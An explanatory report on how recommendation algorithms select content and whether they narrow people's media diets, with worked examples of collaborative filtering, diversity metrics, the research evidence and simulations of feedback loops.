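# Recommendation Algorithms and the Range of What People Read, Watch and Hear

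## How recommendation systems choose what people see

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually based on records of past behaviour. The items can be films, songs, short videos, news articles or products. Examples include Netflix's home screen, TikTok's For You feed and the automatic mixes on music services. Companies built these systems because their catalogues had grown too large for anyone to look through, but critics ask whether the systems narrow what people come across. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, illustrated both the appeal and the worry when he told Mineo (2026), in *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*, that he likes recommendation algorithms and has no wish to see anything about hockey, advanced physics or Bach.

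Exposure is whatever appears in front of a person, such as the posts in a feed or the rows on a home screen, and consumption is what the person then opens, plays, reads or watches. A recommender controls exposure but only influences consumption, so the two can differ. For example, a home screen may offer forty documentaries to somebody who goes on watching football.

Before recommendation software, newspaper editors chose the day's stories, radio programmers chose which records to play and how often, and shop buyers chose what to stock. Television viewers picked from whatever was playing on perhaps 10 to 20 favourite channels, according to *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015). Editors, programmers and buyers each made one selection for a whole audience, and a newspaper could not print a different front page for each reader. Personalised recommendation uses data about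 the individual to make roughly that kind of separate selection for each person, and does so again at every visit.

### One recommendation, step by step

Suppose a listener, Ana, opens a music app with tens of millions of songs. The app has a fraction of a second to fill her screen, too little time to look closely at every song. Platforms therefore use a series of filters, each slower and more exact than the one before. According to *TGR* (2026), a paper on industrial recommenders, the industry has commonly used this staged design for a decade.

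The first stage, called candidate generation, narrows the catalogue from as many as billions of items on the largest platforms to a few hundred. A common method gives each listener and each song a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that songs with the same audience have similar embeddings. The software then fetches the songs whose embeddings are closest to the listener's. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models to Overcome Recommender System Challenges* (2025) explains that designers would rather let in some poor candidates than miss good ones, because a more computationally demanding model filters the list next. That model cannot recover songs missed at this stage.

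The model that takes more computing power ranks the candidates. For each one, it estimates how likely Ana is to do something measurable, such as click, keep listening, finish the song or save it. This is called engagement prediction, and the platform must decide how much each behaviour counts. Suppose the model gives song X a 60% chance that Ana finishes it and a 5% chance that she saves it, and gives song Y 50% and 20%. A platform that counts only finished songs ranks X first. A platform that values a save at twice a finished song scores X at 0.60 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.70 and Y at 0.50 + 2 × 0.20 = 0.90, so it ranks Y first. The predictions are the same in both cases, but the order changes with the weights the company's staff choose. Netflix predicts signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, which it uses as stand-ins for whether a member will keep subscribing, according to *Recommendation Quality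 and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026).

The steps so far could still fill the top ten with songs by one singer. A last step, re-ranking, spreads similar items out and applies business rules. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists diversity, fairness and monetisation among the aims of this step. Netflix had a version of it by 2015. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe software that chose rows for each member's home screen from tens of thousands of possibilities and weighed the variety of the page as well as its relevance, partly because moods change and households share accounts. Engineers can increase or decrease variety at this step without changing the model that predicts behaviour.

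The stages have begun to merge. Instagram now ranks whole sequences of Reels, its short videos, instead of scoring each one separately. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said in October 2026 that the quarter's ranking changes had raised time spent on Reels by over 4%, and credited the sequence model with part of the gain (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth*). Other companies use generative models, which output a list of items much as a chatbot outputs words. *TGR* includes examples that replace the candidate stage or the ranking stage, and one advertising system that replaces the entire pipeline.

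The signals these systems use are changing too. Spotify (2026) told investors that it used to rely on skips and saves to infer what listeners wanted, and that listeners can now tell it in plain language.

### Collaborative filtering

Collaborative filtering is the classic way for software to judge whether a song suits Ana before she has heard it. It predicts one person's behaviour from the behaviour of others with a similar record. An example with four listeners and five songs shows how it works. A tick means that the listener has played the song.

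| | Song A | Song B | Song C | Song D | Song E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Ben | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Carla | | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Dev | | | | ✓ | ✓ |

Ana has not heard C, D or E. The system first measures how similar each other listener is to her. One simple measure divides the number of songs both have played by the number at least one of them has played. Ana and Ben share two songs out of three, for a score of 0.67. Ana and Carla share one out of three, for 0.33, and Ana and Dev share none, for 0.

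The system then scores each unheard song by adding up the scores of the people who have played it. Song C gets 0.67 from Ben, song D gets 0.33 from Carla and nothing from Dev, and song E gets 0, so the system recommends song C.

The system based its choice on Ben's record, without any information about how the songs sound. This method can link songs that no music expert would group together, but it cannot score a song that nobody has played, and it has little evidence about a song with few plays. Aridor and colleagues describe the usual result, popularity bias, in which recommenders default to popular titles when they have little data on lesser-known ones. Whatever Ana does with song C also goes into the table, so the system's recommendations affect the data it uses for later ones.

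Real tables of viewers and titles have millions of rows and are almost entirely blank. Matrix factorisation, the method Netflix relied on around 2015, handles this by representing each viewer and each title as a short list of numbers. Combining a viewer's numbers with a title's reproduces the known entries and fills in the missing ones. Newer models process a person's history in order, so that this morning's choices can count differently from last year's.

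### Three other ways to make a list

A popularity list ranks songs by total plays and is the same for everyone. In the table, song B leads with three plays. The most popular song that Ana has not heard is D, with two, so a popularity list recommends D to her, whereas collaborative filtering recommended C. A chronological feed shows the newest items from the accounts a person follows and makes no predictions. What she sees therefore depends on whom she follows and when she looks.

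The French music service Deezer offers both playlists that its staff assemble using their own judgement, such as "Rock & Chill", and a personal mix called "flow" that its software builds for each listener (*Follow the guides*, 2021). Spotify still promotes hand-selected playlists, arguing that they give artists and fans "a common cultural reference point" when so much listening is individual. Whether people share the same music is a separate question from how varied each person's listening is.

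Few products use only one of these methods. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that Netflix's main personalised ranking worked better when it also gave substantial weight to a title's overall popularity. Netflix's "Because You Watched" rows drew on lists of similar titles that were the same for every member, but the company personalised which rows each member saw.

The benefit of personalisation therefore depends on the alternative. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) estimated that replacing Netflix's present system with something simpler would reduce engagement by 4% for matrix factorisation, 12% for a popularity list and 16% for random suggestions. Companies quote much larger percentages, but by these estimates most viewing would continue even with random suggestions.

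### How much viewing and listening starts from a recommendation

The best-known of those percentages is Netflix's. Aridor and colleagues, all of whom worked for the company during the research, write that recommendations drive approximately 80% of the 97 billion hours that subscribers watched in the first half of 2026. That percentage goes back to Gomez-Uribe and Hunt in 2015, who attributed about 80% of hours to the recommender and the remaining 20% to search. By their count, a member who resumes a series from the Continue Watching row has followed a recommendation. More recently, Zielnicki and colleagues at Netflix have used a narrower definition that excludes that row, which would presumably give a lower share.

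In the antitrust case *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that people spend more than 70% of their time on TikTok in the For You feed. It also found that Americans spend only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, on content from friends. The rest includes posts from accounts that users chose to follow as well as recommendations. But most of Americans' time on Instagram now goes to Reels, which the court found come entirely from accounts the viewer has neither friended nor followed.

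With music, by contrast, listeners seem to choose most of what they hear themselves, at least in somewhat older data. In the Deezer histories used in *Modeling Activity-Driven Music Listening with PACE* (2024), which run from January 2022 to May 2023, about 80% of streams were ones listeners chose from their own libraries or the search bar. Spotify's 2026 investor presentation cites 3.4 trillion "taste signals" a day but doesn't give the share of listening that starts from its recommendations.

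The gap between video and music is partly real, because people replay songs far more than films, and partly a result of how companies count. In its old figure, Netflix attributed a resumed series to the recommender, while Deezer attributes a replayed song to the listener, even if an automatic mix introduced the song a year earlier.

All these shares also leave out what happens before anyone opens the app. EMARKETER's *Streamers lose content discovery influence as social media shapes viewing choices* cites a survey in which 68% of viewers made at least some of their viewing decisions outside TV apps before they started streaming. If someone hears about a series at work and then clicks on it on the home screen, the company records that click as a success for the recommender.

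The largest gap in such figures is that a viewing can start from a recommendation without happening because of it. Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026) gives the example of the animated film *K-Pop Demon Hunters*, a hit of 2025 whose success could owe more to the film or more to Netflix's promotion of it. Zielnicki and colleagues tried to separate the two across the catalogue. They compared a viewer to whom Netflix recommends a title with an average viewer to whom it does not, and divided the difference in their chances of watching into three parts. Selection accounted for 51.3%, because the first viewer was more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 6.8% was the effect of recommending the title to an average viewer. The remaining 41.9% was targeting, the extra effect of showing it to someone receptive. On this evidence, recommendations do change what people watch, but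 by much less than the 80% figure suggests.

### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers who study narrowing use four methods, and much of the disagreement between them comes from asking one method to answer another's question.

A comparison of logs looks for patterns in records of what people did. *Follow the guides*, for example, sorts about 51 million plays on Deezer by whether the listener, an editor or an algorithm picked the song, and compares them with the playlists of 39 French radio stations. Logs capture a great deal of real behaviour, but they are weak evidence about causes. If heavy users of automatic mixes play fewer artists, the mixes may have narrowed their listening, or people who want undemanding background music may prefer mixes.

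In an audit with simulated accounts, researchers open new accounts, script each one to behave in a set way (for example, one watches only cooking videos and another only party politics) and record what the platform serves. Because the researchers fix the behaviour, they can attribute differences between the feeds to the platform's response, apart from some random variation. An audit measures only exposure. Scripted accounts don't get bored, search for something else or put the phone down as people do, so their feeds may be more extreme than any person's.

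A computer simulation replaces the people, and often the platform too, with a model. Researchers can simulate years of use in an afternoon and change one assumption at a time, which makes the method good for showing how narrowing could happen, though not whether it does. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), who reviewed 144 studies in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, warn that simulations rest on heavy assumptions and may not match the real world. The 4%, 12% and 16% losses at Netflix are simulated, but the simulation is more closely tied to real data than some. Zielnicki and colleagues fitted their model to the records of two million users and checked it against an experiment in which Netflix deliberately showed people more or less of certain categories. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86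 with the switches that the experiment revealed.

Randomised experiments give the strongest evidence about cause because they assign people to different systems by chance, so any lasting difference between the groups must come from the systems. From February to April 2025, Netflix ran an experiment on more than 8.5 million subscribers, keeping one group on a frozen version of its recommender for 60 days while the other received every improvement as it came out. Aridor and colleagues found that the improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the share of first plays that came from recommendations by 0.5%. The effects are tiny because the experiment compared two versions of a personalised system, and it cannot show what either group would have watched without one.

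Pappalardo and colleagues describe two further problems with experiments. Only the platforms can easily run them, and outsiders seldom see the results. People in different groups also influence each other. A subscriber on the frozen system may start a series because a colleague on the improved one recommended it, and such conversations can shrink the difference that the researchers measure.

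## What it means for a media diet to narrow, and how it is measured

The sentence "the algorithm has narrowed what Ana listens to" leaves four things open. It could refer to the genres she hears or the number of artists. It could describe Ana alone or listeners in general. "Listens to" could mean the songs the software offered or the ones she played. The comparison could be with her listening last year, with the radio, or with an app without recommendations. Researchers who settle these points differently can study the same service correctly and still disagree about whether it narrows what people hear.

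### In what, for whom, at which stage, compared with what

A media diet can narrow in topic, genre, viewpoint or source without narrowing in the others. *How should we measure filter bubbles?* (2023) followed readers of two western European news sites that recommended articles by collaborative filtering. The variety of topics in a reader's recommendations fell slightly in the first weeks after sign-up, but the researchers found no evidence of a fall in political variety. Which of the two matters depends on why people want variety. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) derives its measures of news diversity from theories of democracy, and a music service has no obvious need for such measures.

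Measures of diversity also differ in whose media diet they describe. Individual diversity is how varied one person's exposure or consumption is. Aggregate diversity is how widely a whole audience's consumption spreads over the available items. Overlap is how much two people's consumption has in common. A single change to a recommender can raise individual diversity while lowering aggregate diversity.

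The stage at which variety is measured matters because software and people both do some of the selecting. A 2015 study of Facebook separated the news links that a person's friends shared from those that appeared in the person's feed, those the person clicked and those the person liked. The ranking is responsible for any drop in variety between sharing and feed, and the person for any drop between feed and click. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), Messing, who co-wrote the study while working at Facebook, concedes that it did not account for Facebook's friend suggestions. These also influence who a person's friends are, so the starting pool is not purely the person's choice.

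Whether a media diet has narrowed also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose Ana's automatic mix spreads her plays over the equivalent of six genres, her local radio station plays three, and she covers nine when she searches for herself. The mix widens her listening compared with the radio but narrows it compared with her own searching. Readers can easily miss the baseline in a headline result. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) tested personalised podcast recommendations on Spotify against a list of the ten podcasts most popular with people of the same age group, gender and country, not against having no recommendations.

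Many studies of filter bubbles compare a person with their own past and treat a fall in variety as the sign of a bubble. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, object that such a fall may only mean that the system has learned what somebody likes. They instead use language models to simulate 200 users and run each simulated user twice, once told to seek out unfamiliar items and once told to rely on the recommendations. The score is the number of categories the system shows to the explorers divided by the number it shows to the followers, averaged over eight rounds. A low score indicates a severe bubble, because exploring added little variety. In one of their tests, making the users more exploratory slowed the loss of variety more than switching to a different recommendation model did.

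The ratio would be about 1 both for a system that showed everyone random items and for one that showed everyone the same narrow selection, since exploring makes no difference in either case. It therefore needs a separate measure of variety alongside it. *PersonaAct* (2026), which runs simulated users on the Chinese video platforms Bilibili, Douyin and Kuaishou, reports both the breadth of a bubble, meaning the variety of categories a user sees, and its depth, meaning how hard it is to get out.

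### Counting categories

The simplest measure of variety is coverage, the number of categories a person has sampled divided by the number available. Coverage ignores proportions, so someone who watches 99 football videos and one cooking video scores the same as someone who watches 50 of each.

Shannon entropy, which comes from information theory, takes the proportions into account. If p₁ is the share of a person's viewing that goes to category 1, p₂ the share that goes to category 2, and so on up to category n, the entropy is

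H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

where ln is the natural logarithm and an untouched category adds nothing. Entropy is 0 when all the viewing falls in one category. It reaches its maximum, ln n, when the viewing divides evenly among all n.

An entropy of 0.69 means little to most readers, so it helps to convert it into an effective number, the number of equally used categories that would give the same entropy:

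effective number = e^H

Two categories used equally have an entropy of 0.69 and an effective number of 2. The viewer with 99 football videos and one cooking video has an entropy of 0.056 and an effective number of 1.06, as we would expect for someone who watches almost only football. Some researchers instead use 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, which gives even less weight to rarely used categories and comes to 1.02 for this viewer.

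Converting entropy to an effective number of categories also helps prevent percentages from being misread. Going from four equally used categories to eight doubles the effective number but raises entropy by only 50%. Similarly, a 10% fall in entropy does not mean that people use 10% fewer categories.

### One person, a whole audience and pairs of people

Holtz and colleagues give a small example of how each person's media diet can widen while the range consumed by the whole audience narrows. A platform has four users and four items, A, B, C and D. At first the users consume one item each, all different. Then the platform introduces a recommender, and everybody consumes both A and B.

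Each person used to consume one item and now consumes two equally, so the individual effective number rises from 1 to 2. Together, the four people used to spread their consumption evenly over four items and now spread it evenly over two, so the aggregate effective number falls from 4 to 2.

Researchers often measure the aggregate side with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. Here it measures how unequally the plays fall on the items. With n items, where item i has xᵢ plays and the average is x̄, the coefficient is

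G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs i, j) / (2n²x̄)

The Gini coefficient, G, is 0 when every item gets the same number of plays and approaches 1 when one item out of very many gets them all. Suppose four items, A, B, C and D, start with one play each. Every difference between them is 0, so G is 0. Later, A and B have four plays each and C and D have none, so the average is 2. Counting each pair in both orders, eight pairs differ by 4, which adds up to 32. G is that sum divided by twice the square of the number of items times the average, or 32 / (2 × 16 × 2) = 0.5.

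Overlap changes the most. The measure used to compare Ana with Ben, the number of items both have used divided by the number either has used, rises from 0 to 1 for every pair.

| | One item each: A, B, C, D | Everybody: A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number, each person | 1 | 2 |
| Effective number, whole audience | 4 | 2 |
| Gini coefficient over the four items | 0 | 0.5 |
| Overlap between any two people | 0 | 1 |

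Someone who cares about each person's range would welcome this recommender, but the makers of C and D would not. The Gini coefficient also depends on which items are counted. Anyone who left out C and D because nobody plays them any more would get a Gini of 0 and conclude that consumption is perfectly equal.

Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, build the distinction between one person and many into their definition of a filter bubble. They place every item on a single numerical scale of genre. For each person they take the average position of the items consumed and the variance around it. Inter-user diversity is the variance of those averages across people, and intra-user diversity is the average of the individual variances. They then define

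filter bubble effect = inter-user diversity / intra-user diversity

homogeneity = 1 / √(inter-user diversity² + intra-user diversity²)

Suppose Ana consumes items at positions 1 and 3 on a genre scale, and Ben at 7 and 9. Their averages are 2 and 8, so inter-user diversity, the variance of those averages, is 9. Each person's own items have a variance of 1, so the filter bubble effect is 9 / 1 = 9, and homogeneity is 0.11. Now Ana moves to 3 and 5, and Ben to 5 and 7. Inter-user diversity and the filter bubble effect both drop to 1, and homogeneity rises to 0.71, but each person's range is as wide as before. By this definition, a recommender can reduce the filter bubble effect without broadening what anyone consumes. That may be a reason to report diversity between users and diversity within each user's consumption separately instead of as a ratio. Placing genres on a single scale is also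 a strong simplification, since it is hard to say whether jazz lies between folk and metal.

### Measuring how different the items are

Entropy and the Gini coefficient treat all categories or items as equally different from one another. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) points out that, when calculated song by song, these measures give a listener who plays two Beatles songs equally often the same score as one who alternates between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. The paper instead uses the generalist-specialist score, which is based on embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar songs close together.

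If a listener has played song j a total of wⱼ times, and sⱼ is that song's embedding, the listener's average position is

m = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

and the score is the average similarity between each song and that position:

GS = (w₁ cos(s₁, m) + w₂ cos(s₂, m) + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A listener who plays two songs with identical embeddings therefore scores 1. If the embeddings are at right angles and the songs get equal play, the average lies at 45 degrees to each, and the score is cos 45° = 0.71. Specialists score higher than generalists, which is the reverse of entropy.

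The score depends on the quality of the embeddings. Spotify computed these from more than 850 million playlists, most of them made by users, so two songs count as similar when people tend to put them in the same playlists, whatever they sound like. The score mostly agrees with simpler measures. Anderson and colleagues found a correlation of −0.77 between it and entropy over genres, which is strong, but a good number of listeners could still count as broad on one measure and narrow on the other.

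### People who consume more look broader

The number of genres a person hears depends partly on how much she listens. If her taste is spread evenly over ten genres and she picks songs at random, she will on average have heard 2.7 genres after three songs and 9.6 after thirty. A service that only persuades people to listen more will therefore seem to broaden their taste.

*A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) measured the share of video categories that each user had interacted with, and compared it with the median user's share to judge who was in a filter bubble. Over seven days, the proportion in a bubble stayed about level among active users and rose steadily among people who watched fewer than three videos a day. The paper concludes that more engaged users do not necessarily have limited tastes. But light use may explain the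 result, because a person who watches two videos a day has little chance to interact with many categories. The figures cannot separate narrow taste from light use.

Anderson and colleagues also found that the least active listeners were somewhat more likely to be specialists. When they tracked people over time, they corrected for this by ranking each listener only against others who had played a similar number of songs. Researchers can also sample the same number of plays from each person's record before computing any measure.

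The median is a problematic threshold for deciding who is in a filter bubble. *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) counts a user as in the bubble when they have seen fewer categories than the median user, so no more than half of all users can ever be in one. If a platform cut everybody from ten categories to five, the median would fall too and the proportion in a bubble would not change.

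### Leaving out the people who consumed nothing

People who consumed nothing have no diet to measure, but leaving them out of the analysis can undo an experiment's randomisation, because the recommender may have influenced who consumed something.

Suppose ten people get a popularity list and another ten get personalised recommendations. In the first group, two people listen to podcasts, each in two categories. In the second, two people do the same, and two others who would otherwise have listened to nothing try one category each. The average among listeners is 2 categories in the first group and 1.5 in the second, which looks like narrowing. The average across all ten people is 0.4 in the first group and 0.6 in the second, which looks like broadening. Both differences come from the two new listeners, because the people who would have listened anyway did not change what they listened to.

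This problem arose in the Spotify podcast experiment, which covered 852,937 subscribers who had never streamed a podcast there. Personalised recommendations raised the number of people who streamed one by about 36%. Among those who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.51% lower in the personalised group, but Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison breaks the random assignment. Across everybody in the experiment, with non-listeners counted as 0, average entropy was 21.16% higher. That comparison keeps the random assignment intact but mostly reflects that more people listened.

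They therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast under either system, and found that personalisation lowered their entropy by 0.070, a drop of about 7% in effective numbers. This is almost the same as the raw gap of 0.071 between the two sets of listeners, which suggests that the newcomers do not account for the narrowing. But nobody can observe who would have listened either way, so the calculation assumes that age, gender and account age capture the relevant differences between those people and the newcomers. People who would have listened either way also streamed slightly fewer podcasts under personalisation, 0.082 fewer on average, and lighter listening by itself lowers entropy.

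### Broad categories hide what happens inside them

Spotify had thirteen podcast categories at the time, one of which was sports and recreation, so a listener who gave up cricket and cycling podcasts for football alone would have had the same entropy as before. In *Uncovering the Deep Filter Bubble*, Sukiennik, Gao and Li (2024) call this a "deep" filter bubble, in which people see narrow content within their broad interests. They looked for it on a Chinese short-video platform by sorting videos into categories at three levels of detail. According to Feng and colleagues' summary, the bubble gets stronger as the categories get finer.

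Some of that increase is inevitable if the measure is coverage, because a keen viewer can watch something from each of thirteen categories but nobody can do so for a thousand. A finer classification is useful mainly for comparing people, systems or dates at the same level of detail, since a low score at the finest level is weak evidence of a narrow diet by itself.

Broad categories can also make an algorithm appear to cause a separation that existed before it acted. The segregation index that political researchers use is 0 when liberals and conservatives visit the same outlets in the same proportions, and 1 when they share none. In a 2023 study in *Science*, González-Bailón and colleagues calculated the index on Facebook for the stories that could have reached people and for those that did. Counted by website, segregation was higher after Facebook's ranking than before it. Messing objects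 that websites are the wrong unit, because a site such as YouTube hosts material from both the far left and the far right. If conservatives and liberals share different YouTube videos, a count by website records them as sharing the same source. González-Bailón and colleagues also warned that counting by website probably understates segregation. Counted by individual story, segregation was much higher overall, but on average ranking did not increase it. The count by story is the better measure here, and it shows that most of the separation existed before the ranking.

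### What 129 studies found

*A systematic review of echo chamber research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers 129 studies of echo chambers and filter bubbles on social media. Of these, 76 found such a phenomenon, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no evidence of one. The results tended to vary with how researchers defined and measured echo chambers and filter bubbles.

Studies usually found an echo chamber when they defined it by homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves, or when they used records of behaviour on a platform, such as who reposts whom. Studies of the content people come across tended not to find one, and neither did surveys of a person's whole media diet, including television and newspapers. Both results can be true of the same person. Somebody who reposts only members of her own party may also see plenty of posts by its opponents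 and watch the same evening news as everyone else. She would appear to be in an echo chamber in a study of her reposts but not in a survey of her media diet.

This tally counts every study equally, whatever its size or quality. Hartmann and colleagues did not combine the results statistically, so the 76 do not show how strong the effects are. The United States accounts for 54 of the studies. The review is also inconsistent about experiments, reporting in one passage that most find echo chambers and in another that their results are mixed.

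An earlier review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* (Ross Arguedas, Robertson and colleagues, 2022), reached a very different conclusion. It concluded that echo chambers are much less widespread than people commonly assume, and found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis. Part of the disagreement comes from the two terms. An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear views they already share, whatever the cause, while a filter bubble is a narrowing caused by personalisation. A study that finds like-minded people clustering on a platform is evidence for an echo chamber, but it can't show whether there is a filter bubble unless it also isolates the effect of the recommender.

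## How a system that learns from clicks can narrow its own choices

A recommender can narrow what it shows without anyone at the company intending it. The system shows a person some items, records which ones she clicks, updates its estimate of what she likes and uses the new estimate to choose the next items. She can click only on what she is shown, so the data from each round reflect the system's earlier choices as well as her taste. This feedback loop narrows her feed when a small difference in clicks leads the system to show some kinds of items more than others, which then makes the difference in clicks larger.

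### Two topics and twenty rounds

Suppose Ana clicks on topic A 55% of the time the app shows it, and on topic B 45% of the time. The app starts by giving each topic half of the feed. After that, each topic's share of the feed equals its share of the clicks in the round before. If A has a share s in one round, its share in the next is

s′ = 0.55s / (0.55s + 0.45(1 − s))

With 100 items in the first round, 50 on each topic, Ana clicks on average 27.5 items about A and 22.5 about B, so A gets 55% of the second round. She then clicks 30.25 items about A and 20.25 about B, and A gets about 60% of the third. Every round multiplies the ratio of A to B by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, so the ratio reaches 7.4 after ten rounds and 55 after twenty.

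Exploration, which means deliberately showing items whose appeal to the user is uncertain, changes the outcome. Suppose the app always splits a fifth of the feed evenly between the topics and applies the old rule to the rest:

s′ = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.55s / (0.55s + 0.45(1 − s))

The share stops changing when s′ = s, which works out to s² = 0.45, or s = 0.67.

| Rounds completed | A's share without exploration | A's share with a fifth split evenly |
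|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 54% |
| 5 | 73% | 63% |
| 10 | 88% | 66% |
| 20 | 98% | 67% |

After twenty rounds the effective number of topics is 1.09 without exploration and 1.88 with it. Less exploration helps less. If the app splits a tenth of the feed evenly, A settles near 79%, and with a twentieth it settles near 88%. Exploration also gets the company roughly 6% fewer clicks from Ana, who clicks 55 of every 100 items when A fills the whole feed and about 52 when A has 67% of it.

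The app mistakenly counts clicks without dividing them by the number of times it showed each topic. Ana's click rate on A is 55% in every round, however much of the feed A takes up. If the app divided the feed in proportion to click rates, the split would stay at 55 to 45. If it showed only the topic with the higher click rate, B would disappear immediately. The narrowing therefore depends on the rule that turns clicks into exposure, as well as on Ana's taste.

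The example assumes that Ana's tastes never change, that she never tires of A, and that she never finds B outside the feed, such as through a search or a friend. Boredom alone could change the result a great deal. Suppose her click rate on a topic falls by 2 percentage points for every 10 points of the feed that the topic gains, and rises by 2 for every 10 it loses. Even without exploration, A then stops at 75% of the feed, where her click rate is 50% for both topics.

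### Training on the system's own output

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) also simulates users with fixed tastes, but its recommenders are more realistic. A hundred users each consume one item per step and never repeat one, while ten new items arrive at every step. Users choose by combining their own estimate of an item's value with its position in the recommended list. The researchers tested a popularity list, matrix factorisation, a system that matches item attributes to users and one that relies on friends' choices. They compared these with random suggestions and with an ideal recommender that knows every user's true preferences.

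In one version, each system trained once, after 50 steps, and overlap between similar users rose slightly above the level that the ideal recommender produced, then fell back to it. In the other version, the systems retrained at every step on data that their own recommendations had shaped. Overlap rose above the ideal recommender's level and kept rising, but users did not get correspondingly more value from what they consumed. Those who got the least value tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data to allow for the system's influence raised value and reduced overlap. The app in the two-topic example needs roughly this correction.

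This is evidence that repeated training can make people more alike, but weaker evidence about any one person's range. It also doesn't account for engineers, who keep improving a real system while the feedback loop runs. In the 2026 Netflix experiment, Aridor and colleagues found that a better recommender moved plays from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles. They attribute this to weaker popularity bias, because the newer system learns more from limited data.

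*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who take an item from a recommended list with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise choose without help. The simulation starts from the purchase records of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 users of the music site Last.fm, and the recommenders retrain periodically. By the end, users who relied more on recommendations could have more varied consumption than those who relied on them less. But at any fixed adoption rate, each user's variety fell over time with every recommender tested.

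The paper calls the apparent gain in variety illusory. That seems too strong, because one result compares people who rely on a recommender to different degrees, while the other compares people with their own past. The recommender may not be the cause of the fall in variety over time. When simulated users choose for themselves, 40% of their options are items popular with everyone and another 40% are items they already consume most, so the rule for independent choice favours repetition too.

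### When exposure changes what people like

Repeated exposure may also change a person's tastes. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's interest in item a at time t as a number, μₜ(a), and measure how far her interests have moved from where they began:

distance = √[(μₜ(a₁) − μ₀(a₁))² + (μₜ(a₂) − μ₀(a₂))² + …]

The researchers call the loop degenerate if a user's interest in an item can move without limit from its starting point. They consider the case where a click on the item raises interest and ignoring it lowers interest. They prove that if the system keeps showing the item, the loop is degenerate under mild conditions: above some threshold, interest must always have some chance of rising further, and below it, some chance of falling further. Interest will then eventually move beyond any given distance from its starting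 point, though it may come back. If the average drift away from the threshold also stays above some minimum size, and each change in interest is limited in size, interest never comes back.

The researchers then simulated a user who sees five items at a time for 5,000 steps. Every recommender except a random one quickly narrowed its choices to the five items that clicks reinforced most. A system that knew the user's current interests perfectly narrowed its choices faster than two that had to learn by trial and error, so in this model better prediction makes the problem worse. Even with random suggestions, the user's interests slowly drifted. Exploration usually slowed the process, but it could also speed it up by helping the system find the items most prone to runaway interest. The researchers propose a steady supply of new items, so that the system never has to show any one item endlessly.

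These results show what would happen if interest worked this way, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that we typically do not know how it works in the real world. Their main example assumes that people never tire of anything, but most people have tired of a song after hearing it too often.

Samsun Knight, who teaches marketing at the University of Toronto, published a model in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026 in which enjoyment of a style rises with the first exposures, peaks and then falls. Knight explains in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* that a platform can go wrong at both ends of this curve, by dropping unfamiliar music before listeners have had time to appreciate it and by playing favourites after listeners have tired of them. His example is hip-hop, which took two decades to become the best-selling music in America. An algorithm that tested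 it on disco listeners in 1978 might have recorded low engagement and stopped promoting it.

Boredom limits the narrowing in the two-topic example because its effect shows up in the next round of clicks. Knight argues that real platforms may miss boredom because their tests run for weeks or months, while tastes develop over years. A platform may also treat engagement as a fixed fact about the music rather than partly a result of its own choices. Suppose an app plays Ana the same style every day and predicts that she will tire of it within a month. The prediction comes true, but only because the app played that style every day. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium.

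In Knight's model, moderately inaccurate predictions can leave listeners better off, because mistakes give them a break from overplayed music and introduce them to unfamiliar music, but too much error makes them worse off. Salvador (2026), in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, points out that Knight's paper analyses no subscriber data and that a platform could add variety deliberately instead of by mistake. Researchers could test the model's prediction that systems built for short-term engagement will produce narrower recommendations and faster boredom than human editors do. Knight also writes that Spotify's algorithm has become noticeably more conservative in recent years, but he gives no measurements.

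### When people do not know what they will like

In all these models, the recommender is the likely cause of the narrowing. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, show how people could narrow their consumption without one. They wanted to explain why a 2014 study of film viewers found narrowing even among people who did not follow recommendations.

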